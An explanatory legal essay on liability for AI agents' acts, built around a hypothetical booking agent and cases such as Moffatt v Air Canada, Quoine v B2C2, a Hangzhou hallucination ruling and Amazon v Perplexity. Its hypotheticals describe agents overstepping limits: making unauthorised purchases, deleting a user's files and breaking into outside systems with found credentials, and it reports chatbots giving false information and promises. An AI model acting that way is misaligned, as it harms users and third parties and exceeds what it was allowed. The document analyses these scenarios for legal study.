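# Who answers for what an AI agent does: early rulings, statutes and their effect on attribution

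## Who could be made to answer for an AI agent's act?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text and leaves the next step to a person, an agent takes that step itself. When its action costs somebody money, the law has to settle who bears the cost. Courts and legislatures in North America and Europe have only begun to do so. Most of the law that applies is old law on contracts, negligence, faulty products and computer intrusion. A few newer rules deal with AI or software by name, including a California statute in force since January 2026 and an EU directive that member states must turn into national law by 9 December 2026.

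In a hypothetical case, Ana asks a travel firm's booking agent to arrange a trip. Another company built the agent, using a model that a third company had trained. The agent does three things nobody asked for: it buys Ana the wrong ticket, which is non-refundable and costs 600 euros; it deletes her private photo archive while clearing space; and it enters a hotel's computer system with credentials it found.

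### The people behind the agent

Four parties had a part in what happened. The model developer trained the model and shaped how reliably it follows instructions, but knows nothing about Ana. The agent builder chose the agent's tools and decided whether it must ask before spending money or deleting files. The travel firm is the deployer, the business that offered the agent to customers. Ana, the user, worded the request and gave the agent access to her files. If the law doesn't make any of them pay for someone else's loss, the victim bears it. Ana would bear the losses from the ticket and the photos, and the hotel would bear the loss from the break-in.

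Real supply chains are often longer. A working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials also listed the firms that supply an agent's tools and the platforms on which builders assemble it in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *AI and the Law* (2025), from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, adds those who collect and prepare training data. Several of these parties may share responsibility for one loss. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a business builds its agent on an open model that anyone can download and runs it on a cloud company's machines.

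The agent is missing from the list because Ana cannot sue it. A defendant needs legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, owe duties and face a lawsuit in its own name. Humans and companies have it, but AI systems do not, and the Law Commission concludes that nobody can sue or prosecute them. Even if Ana could sue the agent, it has no bank account, so a judgment against it would not return her 600 euros. Air Canada once argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity", as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts, but the tribunal rejected the argument.

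This could change, since legal systems can grant legal personality. India has granted it to temples and New Zealand to a river. The Law Commission sets out the case for extending it to some AI systems. Doing so might fill "liability gaps", where no person or company is liable for what an AI system did, and might encourage innovation by separating developers from the liability. The main objection is that this separation could also help companies avoid responsibility. A travel firm, for example, could blame an agent that was legally responsible but had no money to pay damages. The Commission makes no proposal and doubts that any current system is advanced enough to justify legal personality.

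Some US states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

### Rules that can move a loss

Ana's first recourse is her contract with the travel firm, which may settle who pays for a wrong booking. The hotel has no contract with anyone in the chain, so its position depends on the *default rule*, which determines who bears a loss when no contract or special provision does. In most legal systems, victims bear their own losses unless they can show a legal ground for shifting them to someone else.

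The usual ground is *negligence*, liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her damage, and that damage of that type was foreseeable. Ana might argue that a careful builder would have made the agent ask before it deleted a photo archive. The ticket is a harder negligence claim because her 600 euros are a pure economic loss, lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. English and American courts award such losses in negligence only in limited circumstances, so the contract matters more for the ticket.

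The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led body that sets out how English law applies to new technology, addressed liability for harm caused by AI in a legal statement of July 2026. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is generally unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. On that reading, the company that built Ana's booking agent is more exposed than the company that trained the model. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* also reports the UKJT's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

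The hotel's negligence claim is doubtful on almost every element. IMDA's working group considered a very similar case, in which a user named Alice tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The cloud service that holds her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks the cloud company's servers, disrupting the service and exposing other people's files. The group doubted that the agent's provider had a close enough relationship with the cloud company to owe it a duty, because the same logic would create a duty to the whole world. Members also disagreed about foreseeability. A defendant need only have been able to foresee the type of harm, not the exact way it came about, which favours victims, but hacking is a strange escalation from running errands. Some members replied that everybody knows agents behave unexpectedly, so whoever releases one has accepted the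 risk. The group also recognised that the break-in could have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care, in which case the victim would bear the loss under negligence law.

Could the hotel hold Ana responsible instead? *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) offers a workable test: a user can foresee the steps a task entails. Someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will open the mail program and write the message. But arranging a trip does not entail logging in with somebody else's password.

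Under *strict liability*, the claimant need not prove carelessness, though in product law she must still show a defect. Ana would have to prove that the booking agent was defective, but the builder could not avoid liability by showing how thoroughly it had tested the agent. Members of the IMDA group who liked this approach stressed that it spares victims a technical dispute over training, design and deployment. Others objected that it treats a company that invested in safeguards the same as one that did not. Whether Ana could use it depends on where she lives. In the UK, the strict regime covers "goods", and according to Whittaker's summary, the UKJT thinks that pure software probably does not count as goods.

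*Vicarious liability* makes one party answer for the wrong of another who acts for it, as an employer answers for an employee. If a travel-firm employee had carelessly left the hotel's password where the agent would use it, the firm would answer for the employee's mistake. Whittaker reports that the UKJT rejects treating the agent itself like an employee, because vicarious liability requires the wrongdoer to be a legal person. By contrast, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the literature, describes the legal scholar Lior's proposal to extend the employer's rule to AI agents and combine it with strict liability.

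A court could avoid this dispute by treating the agent as the deployer's instrument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects a court applying Indian law to do so, because the deployer configured the agent, gave it credentials and presented it as acting on the deployer's behalf. The agent's act would then be the travel firm's own act, and the court would not need to decide whether software can commit a wrong. This helps Ana most where the firm's act is enough to create liability, because where the law also requires carelessness, she still has to prove it.

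A *rebuttable presumption* is a fact that a court takes as proved unless the other side disproves it. If a court presumed that a defect in the agent had caused the loss of Ana's photos, the builder would have to show another cause, such as a failing disk. The presumption doesn't change the legal test, but it changes who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Someone harmed by an agent may have little evidence, since Ana sees the empty folder while the companies hold the code and the records.

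### Legal and technical attribution

Lawyers and engineers mean different things by "attributing" an agent's act. *Legal attribution* means treating the act in law as that of a particular person or company. *Technical attribution* is the ability to trace the act to a particular agent and the parties behind it, and to reconstruct how it came about. Either can exist without the other. Ana knows whose agent bought her ticket, but not whether the travel firm must pay. The hotel cannot tell whose agent acted, although it is clear who would be liable if the agent could be traced.

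Technical attribution needs two kinds of information. An *agent identifier* is a mark that shows outsiders which agent is acting and who is behind it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed such identifiers and suggested that a unique one could link an action to the agent's user, developers and deployer. An *action log* is a record of what an agent was told and what it did, usually held by the developer or deployer. With an identifier, the hotel would know whom to contact. It would need the log to learn that Ana had asked only for a trip and that the agent had come across the password along the way.

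Some marks identify only a group of agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release share a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers. The hotel might learn from such a mark which model was at work, but not which business was running it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes one way to address this, called "identity binding", which links an agent to an existing legal identity such as a company's. Logs may include the reasoning that the model wrote out before it acted, but the IMDA paper warns that this text is not always a faithful account of what produced the action.

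Suppose the hotel finds a night-time login with a receptionist's valid password, from an address that belongs to a large cloud company. Even if the law clearly requires whoever answers for the agent to pay, the hotel doesn't know whom to claim against, because nothing in the login points to the travel firm, the builder or Ana. As Chocron and Gressel (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?*, those affected can see the harm but cannot identify the responsible account at the company that hosts the model.

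In Chocron and Gressel's remedy, an authorised party plants distinctive signals in content the agent will read, then asks the model's vendor to search a narrow time window of its session logs for them. They report that the method reliably found the right session in tests with communication, web and cyber agents. It works only if the vendor keeps logs and agrees to search them, and it is of little use to a hotel that planted nothing before the agent arrived.

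Courts can also help identify a wrongdoer. An English judge can order a third party involved in a wrong to disclose who committed it, and a US plaintiff can often sue an unnamed "John Doe" and subpoena the companies that might know the name. Both routes fail if nobody kept a record linking the agent to the wrongdoer, which may give a developer a reason not to keep one.

An agent's act may also involve more than one developer, deployer or user. Srinivasan (2026), on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s site, argues that the liability debate still assumes one of each, although agents from different companies already work together, and that lawmakers should require traceability before harm occurs. The technology for this is new, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether identity systems for agents would be practical at scale.

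### How much weight a source carries

The early law on agents comes from sources of very unequal force.

| Source | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small-claims decision | The dispute between the parties | Other courts may find it persuasive but need not follow it |
| Preliminary-injunction ruling | What a party must do or stop doing until the case ends | The final outcome: the judge weighs who is likely to win, on early evidence |
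| Appellate opinion | Points of law, for the courts below, if it counts as precedent | The facts, where the appeal concerns only a preliminary ruling |
| Complaint | Nothing: it contains one side's allegations | Whether the facts are true and the legal theory sound |
| Bill | Nothing until it becomes law | Its final wording, and whether it passes at all |
| Statute | The rule, from its effective date and within its territory | How courts will read it |
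| EU directive before transposition into national law | The result that member states must reach, and the deadline | The national wording; a private party cannot yet sue another on it |
| EU directive after transposition | Rights and duties under each country's own law | Differences between national laws and courts |

Some of the sources on who answers for an AI agent's act are easily mistaken for settled law. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes a district court that ordered the developer of an AI browser agent to keep it out of a marketplace's password-protected pages. The court found only that the marketplace was likely to succeed, and the order was then on hold pending appeal. Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that the Ohio bill would bar AI systems from bearing liability, but he analyses the bill as introduced. The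 Regulatory Review listed Tennessee's personhood measure as pending in June 2026, while *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists it as passed. Expert statements such as the UKJT's do not bind courts.

The IMDA paper notes that the revised EU Product Liability Directive covers AI systems that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Ana therefore cannot use the new rules yet on 5 December, and an agent that its builder released in October will generally stay under the older ones. If a state missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, Ana still could not sue a private company directly under it. National judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and Ana might have a claim against the state.

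## Is a company bound by what its chatbot or agent says and agrees to?

A company can lose money when its software says something false or agrees to something. A customer who relied on a false statement asks for compensation, while a customer whose order the software accepted, or who was promised something, asks the court to enforce the deal. The best-known chatbot rulings concern false statements. The law on machines that agree to things is older and was written with ticket machines and ordering systems in mind.

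### The Air Canada decision

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the chatbot's answer that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after the trip.

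Moffatt bought an outbound ticket and, five days later, a ticket back, then applied well within the 90 days. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also supplied the link.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's paraphrase of this argument, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat window.

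Moffatt had no lawyer and named no legal ground, so the tribunal supplied one, *negligent misrepresentation*, which can cover a pure economic loss. The claimant must prove five things, and the tribunal found all of them:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The chatbot's answer was misleading, as the airline's own page showed.
- Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
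- Moffatt relied on the answer, and reasonably so, since a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is right and another wrong.
- The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

The tribunal set the damages at the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. An airline employee had told Moffatt by phone that this fare was about 380 dollars each way. Air Canada was best placed to know the true figure and produced no other, so the tribunal used 380. With taxes and charges, that came to 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. Interest of 36.14 and 125 in tribunal fees brought the total to 812.02. (On the decision's own figures the damages should have been 670.88. It contains two slips of addition, each of ten dollars and each at the passenger's expense.)

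Moffatt used a screenshot to prove what the chatbot had written. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the decision describes it only in general terms, as an automated system that responds to a visitor's prompts. The decision mentions no log of the conversation, and the tribunal did not need one, because the harmful act was a few lines of text that Moffatt could see and save, and the airline had already admitted that the text was misleading.

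### How far the decision reaches

The ruling binds no other court, and it concerns a chatbot's statement rather than an action, since the chatbot only gave advice and Moffatt made the purchase. The tribunal awarded damages for a careless statement and did not hold Air Canada to the chatbot's offer, although the sum was about the same as if the airline had honoured it.

The weakest step in the tribunal's reasoning is its finding that Air Canada was careless. The tribunal explained why a customer should not have to check one page of a website against another, but that doesn't show that the airline was careless. It had no evidence about testing or monitoring to help it judge the airline's care. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets this gap and suggests that Air Canada might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. He also passes on a report in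 the Canadian Bar Association's magazine that the chatbot did not use AI at all, which would mean that the most cited ruling on AI liability is about conventional software.

Legal scholars discussed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* on a mailing list within a week. Hedley (2024) introduced it as a low-level decision that had "only rather superficially analyzed" the problem. Kelvin Low thought the central passage was plainly correct, since a business may use whatever technology it likes to make statements but should expect to be liable if they are false. He was more curious about the contract. Air Canada had relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets its conditions of carriage, but didn't give the tribunal a copy, so nobody knows whether those terms would have protected it. Daly (2024) replied that an employee had represented the airline and that the tribunal generally doesn't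 allow lawyers. A properly argued defence might have led to a more careful decision, but not necessarily a different outcome.

A German court has since given much fuller reasons for a similar result. Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, is run by two doctors known in Germany as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 its website chatbot told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which neither is, and offered to book an appointment. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued under the law against misleading commercial practices, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on 12 May 2026.

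Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside contractor had built and trained it, and that the training material was the company's own accurate web text. It added that nobody could tell whether the false answers came from the wording of the questions, faulty training data, missing safeguards or a combination. The court accepted that outsiders could not reconstruct how the chatbot reached an answer, but held that legal attribution did not require this kind of technical attribution. Aesthetify had chosen to put the chatbot on its site and could control what it said. It had shown this control after the association complained, when it had an instruction and a keyword filter added and the false answers stopped.

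The ruling is not final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reported in June that the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) considers the Canadian and German decisions together and suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on their own websites. That reading fits *Moffatt*, where the tribunal found negligence without examining what the airline had done. Hamm is weaker evidence for it, because German law does not require fault for an injunction against a misleading practice. DLA Piper knew of no comparable US decision in June 2026.

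### Contracts that no person reads

The basic rule that a company can be bound by agreements made through its machines is more than fifty years old. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning explained that a car park owner makes an offer by holding out a ticket machine as ready to take money, and the driver accepts by paying. A year later, as Sookman recounts, a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

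American states later put the point into legislation. Nearly all of them have adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that defines an "electronic agent" as a program, or other automated means, that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing it. Section 14, as published on the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions* page, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also contract with a person, such as a shopper who clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the purchase. A company therefore cannot escape a deal merely because no employee saw it. These rules do not decide whether a shopping agent may enter the seller's system, which is the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

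Section 10 deals with errors, and it gives more protection for those made by people than for those made by programs. A shopper who mistakenly orders eleven chairs instead of one from an automated shop can undo the purchase if the shop gave her no chance to correct the order, such as a confirmation screen. She must promptly tell the seller, take reasonable steps to return the chairs, and have had no benefit from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms. But the right covers an error that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's program. If her own AI agent had ordered the eleven chairs, she would have trouble showing that the right applied and would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is less favorable to her.

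The name "electronic agent" is misleading, because in American law an agent is a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. A program cannot agree in this sense. As Powell explains in an article on AI and legal personhood, the Restatement therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the person using them.

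The category matters when the software does something its owner never wanted. An employee who exceeds her instructions binds her employer only in some situations, chiefly where the employer's own conduct led the customer to believe she had authority (*apparent authority*). A tool has no authority to exceed, so its owner needs some other rule to avoid being bound.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a student article, discusses a story that a British shopkeeper posted on Reddit in February 2026, in which a customer obtained an 80 per cent discount from the shop's AI chat assistant and placed an order worth more than 8,000 pounds. The article argues that courts should apply apparent authority, and that a business should answer for a chatbot that speaks for it. The outcome would then depend on whether the customer reasonably believed in the discount. If the chatbot is instead treated as the shop's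 instrument, the shop made the offer itself and can only plead mistake. That plea works best where the customer knew that something had gone wrong, so the two approaches often lead to the same result. They differ where the customer honestly but unreasonably believed in the discount. Apparent authority then fails, while a strict reading of the instrument rule could still bind the shop.

Companies, unlike programs, can be agents in the full legal sense. Mondaq cites a pending California case against Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants. The court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its tools.

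### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

A mistake can undo a contract when the other side knew about it, and in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide how that rule applies when the other side is a program. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through an algorithm. B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, had programmed the algorithm to offer ether at a "deep price" of 10 bitcoin whenever the exchange's order book was empty or nearly empty. On 19 April 2017, Quoine's systems failed after it had omitted some necessary changes. The failure forced other customers' positions to close and triggered automatic orders to buy ether on their behalf. B2C2 was the only seller left, and its price was roughly 250 times the market rate.

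Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of the exchange's terms, which made filled orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a four-judge majority found Quoine liable.

The majority held that contracts had formed, although neither side knew of them, because both had chosen to trade through algorithms and accept the results. In the common law of mistake, a contract is void if one side was wrong about a term and the other actually knew it. Singapore also has a more flexible rule in *equity*, the branch of law that judges developed to soften strict rules. Under that rule, if the other side behaved unconscionably, it is enough that it should have known of the mistake. B2C2 as a company knew nothing about these trades when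 they happened, and an algorithm has no knowledge. The majority therefore asked whether the programmer wrote the code knowing, or with reason to know, that only somebody acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to profit from that.

A programmer does not have to foresee the particular mistake. The relevant period runs from the programming to the moment of the contract, so what he learns after finishing the code also counts. If he learns that his algorithm is exploiting an error and lets it run in order to profit, he has the necessary knowledge. Deliberately avoiding the truth counts as actual knowledge. Boonen had no such knowledge or purpose. The buyers had also wrongly assumed that the exchange would work, which was not a mistake about a term of the contracts.

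The reasoning in *Quoine* depends on the algorithm being *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always yields the same output. The programmer's state of mind can fairly stand in for the program's behaviour only because he fixed that behaviour in advance. With an agent built on a language model, nobody writes a rule for what to pay for a ticket, and the people who shaped the agent may work for several different companies and know nothing about the deal. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this gap in Singapore's law for systems that run without a human in the loop. The part of *Quoine* most likely to still apply to AI agents is its attention to "the person running the algorithm". A travel firm that noticed its agent buying tickets at obviously mistaken prices, and left it running to profit from the errors, would be in the position the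 court described, and the agent's action log might be evidence against the firm.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), drafted by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), is a template for legislation and binds nobody until a state enacts it. It covers AI as well as deterministic systems. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. This test does not require a court to determine what the programmer was thinking.

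### A promise that did not bind

A Chinese ruling from the end of 2025 went against the apparent consensus in the decisions so far that a business answers for its software. In June 2025 a user of a general-purpose chatbot app asked it about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim and offered him 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, the app acknowledged the error and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

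The court rejected the claim, holding that the promise was not the company's. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, gives the court's four reasons. First, an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot declare an intention or act as somebody's agent, representative or messenger. Second, the company had not used the model as a tool for setting or conveying its own intentions. Third, social attitudes and commercial custom did not yet justify relying on a randomly generated promise. Fourth, there was no evidence that the company had ever indicated it was willing to be bound by the app's output.

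The false information did not make the company liable either. The court classed the app as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. It found that the company had taken reasonable care. The company had put prominent warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and had used common techniques for improving accuracy, such as having the model retrieve documents before it answers. The user also showed no loss, since he produced no evidence that he had missed an application because of the invented campus. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, notes that the full text was still unpublished in February.

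The companies' different roles explain much of the conflict with *Moffatt*. Air Canada was a deployer that put a chatbot on its own website to answer customers' questions about its own fares. It knew the correct answers and could have checked the chatbot's against them. The Chinese company offered a general tool that would write about any subject a user raised. A customer has good reason to treat what an airline's chatbot says about refunds as the airline's word, but a user has very little reason to think that a text generator's maker has agreed, through the text, to pay him 100,000 yuan. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a similar episode, in which an AI offered a Chinese security guard 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with its company and proposed a date for the signing, but the contract never materialised.

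The Hangzhou court's second reason does not rule out the opposite result. A shop that puts an AI agent on its website to quote prices and take orders is using it to convey the shop's intentions, so the shop would find it hard to disown a normal sale. The outcome for an abnormal sale, such as the one with the 80 per cent discount, would be less certain, because the court's doubts about relying on random output might also apply.

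Even providers of general tools can be held responsible for false statements their tools make. A Munich court issued a temporary injunction barring Google from spreading false claims about two publishers through the AI summaries above its search results. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words. A warning to users would have done little for the publishers, since they had not chosen to use the tool.

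The evidence also differed from that in *Moffatt*. The Chinese company defeated the claim of carelessness because it could show its warnings and technical measures, while Air Canada offered no such evidence and lost. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concludes that AI providers should keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings for use in litigation. Where liability depends on fault, a careful company has a reason to keep records about its system. But those records need not include what the system did for a particular customer, which is what that customer would want to see.

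### Ana's ticket

None of these authorities would bind a court in Ana's case, but we can use them to work out her legal position. Suppose she asked for a flight on 12 March and the travel firm's booking agent bought one for 21 March.

Ana has a weak case against the airline that sold the ticket. Its system and the booking agent could form a contract without human review. The airline had no reason to suspect that the date was wrong, so neither *Quoine* nor UNCITRAL's rule on surprises would help her. A protection like section 10 might not help either, since she did not mistype anything. She could argue that she never authorised the purchase. According to Mondaq, the law on when a consumer's AI agent binds the consumer is unsettled, and the answer will probably depend on the authority the consumer gave, how the setup appeared to the seller and whether the agent asked for confirmation. The travel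 firm between Ana and the airline is a legal person, so it can be her agent in the full legal sense, with the software as its tool. A court could then apply the ordinary rules on a human travel agent who books the wrong day.

Ana's claim against the travel firm is much stronger. The firm offered the booking agent to customers as its own service, so its position is closer to Air Canada's than to the Chinese app company's. Ana also lost 600 euros, whereas the Hangzhou user could not prove any loss. If the agent also told her that the ticket was refundable, her claim is very like Moffatt's. If it said nothing false but booked the wrong day, she would argue that the firm had not done what it agreed to do, and in contract she may not need to show why. The firm's terms might still exclude that claim.

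The answer changes if Ana used a general-purpose assistant that she had connected to her own credit card. There would be no travel firm between her and the airline, and UNCITRAL's rule would probably treat her as the person who used the system for that purpose. Her remaining claim would be against the assistant's provider, which could cite its warnings in its defence, as the Chinese company did.

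Proof is also harder for Ana than it was for Moffatt. A screenshot can show that she asked for 12 March, and the ticket shows what she got, but her screen didn't show what happened in between. This matters little if the firm owes her the right ticket regardless of fault, but if she has to prove carelessness, she will need the firm's action log.

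## When an agent acts on someone else's system, is the act the user's or the developer's?

An online shop may welcome customers but refuse their AI agents. If an agent accesses the site anyway on a customer's instructions, the shop could blame the customer or the company that built the agent. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided in August 2026, a US federal appeals court found that the customer was probably the one who had accessed the site. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the pending case about hiring software, a trial court in the same circuit let claims proceed against the vendor as the employers' agent.

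### How Comet shops

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does. Its optional assistant can carry out tasks on websites, including inside a user's password-protected Amazon account. When someone asks it to find a product there, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser view and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate the site. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of this process. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* points out that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The user's browser sends the requests that reach Amazon, following the instructions from Perplexity's servers.

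Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and repeated this once the assistant began shopping there. In a letter dated 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" identification of the agent. Four days later it sued, alleging mainly that Perplexity had disguised the agent as a human user (MLex, *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*, 2025).

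The allegation concerns the *user-agent string*, a short text that a browser normally sends to each website to identify the kind of program making the request. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Perplexity decided not to use a string that would have revealed an active AI agent, and Amazon said that such a string would have let it block the assistant. Amazon characterises this omission as a disguise. The string would have been a simple agent identifier, in the terms used earlier. Without it, Amazon could see whose account was being used, but not whether the customer or Perplexity's software was operating it.

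The companies also disagree about why Amazon objects. Amazon says that attackers could hijack the assistant to steal customers' data and that the assistant worsens the shopping experience. Perplexity replied that Amazon wants to protect its advertising revenue, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertisements, The Indian Express reports in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

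### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA is a criminal law that also lets victims bring civil claims. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

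On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in the federal trial court for Northern California, granted a preliminary injunction. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Facebook users had given Power Ventures permission to enter their accounts, but the company carried on after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission was not enough after that letter. It compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out even if the friend consented to the visit.

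On this reasoning, Amazon's refusal overrode its customers' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold a week later while considering the appeal.

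### The appeals court's argument

On 4 August a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. Chesney had concentrated on whether Amazon authorised the access, but the panel began with who had done the accessing. Its argument, written by Judge Milan Smith, runs as follows:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and that word means a person, including a company.
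2. The assistant is software. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person", in the words that McCarthy quotes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). It therefore cannot be the one who accesses Amazon.
3. To access a computer is to enter it, or a part of it. The panel took this from *Van Buren v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision of 2021 about a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search.
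4. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send instructions, but neither activity by itself takes it into Amazon's servers.
5. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

The second premise, that the assistant is a tool, has attracted the most attention, but it only rules out the assistant itself as the responsible party. A court still has to decide whether the act belongs to the user who gave the order or the company whose servers determined each click. That decision depends on the fourth premise, which is a finding about how Comet works.

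The panel supported its reading with the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve a genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. Congress wrote the CFAA to stop hackers, and Amazon's theory could have made ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity get in. But the panel also named the shopper as the one who accesses Amazon, so if Amazon forbids its customers to use agents, a customer who uses one there might herself lack authorisation. The law professor Eric Goldman asks, in comments below McCarthy's article, whether Amazon could now bring such claims against users. A customer with a valid account has a good defence, because Amazon has allowed her in. Her position would be weaker if Amazon had suspended the account.

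The panel could not overrule *Power Ventures*, so it distinguished the case, reasoning that most of the analysis there concerned authorisation rather than access. It also found little help in a case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to its users, because Comet's assistant does more than collect data passively.

The panel's treatment of the California statute is less convincing. That law also covers someone who knowingly and without permission *causes* a computer to be accessed. A company whose servers send a browser the command to open a page may well cause the access. The panel accepted that "access" may be broader under California law, but said the focus is still on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

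Amazon's evidence of harm was not enough to sustain the injunction. The panel thought the evidence of cyber-risk was limited and the supposed damage to the shopping experience was abstract, since users would blame any bad results on the assistant they had chosen. It added that an injunction would limit consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

### Varying the design

At the hearing in June, Perplexity compared a request to Comet with a search in Safari or Chrome. Google makes Chrome, but nobody thinks Google enters every website its users visit. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) describes the judges as sceptical, although they later ruled for Perplexity. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, defends the result on similar grounds, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

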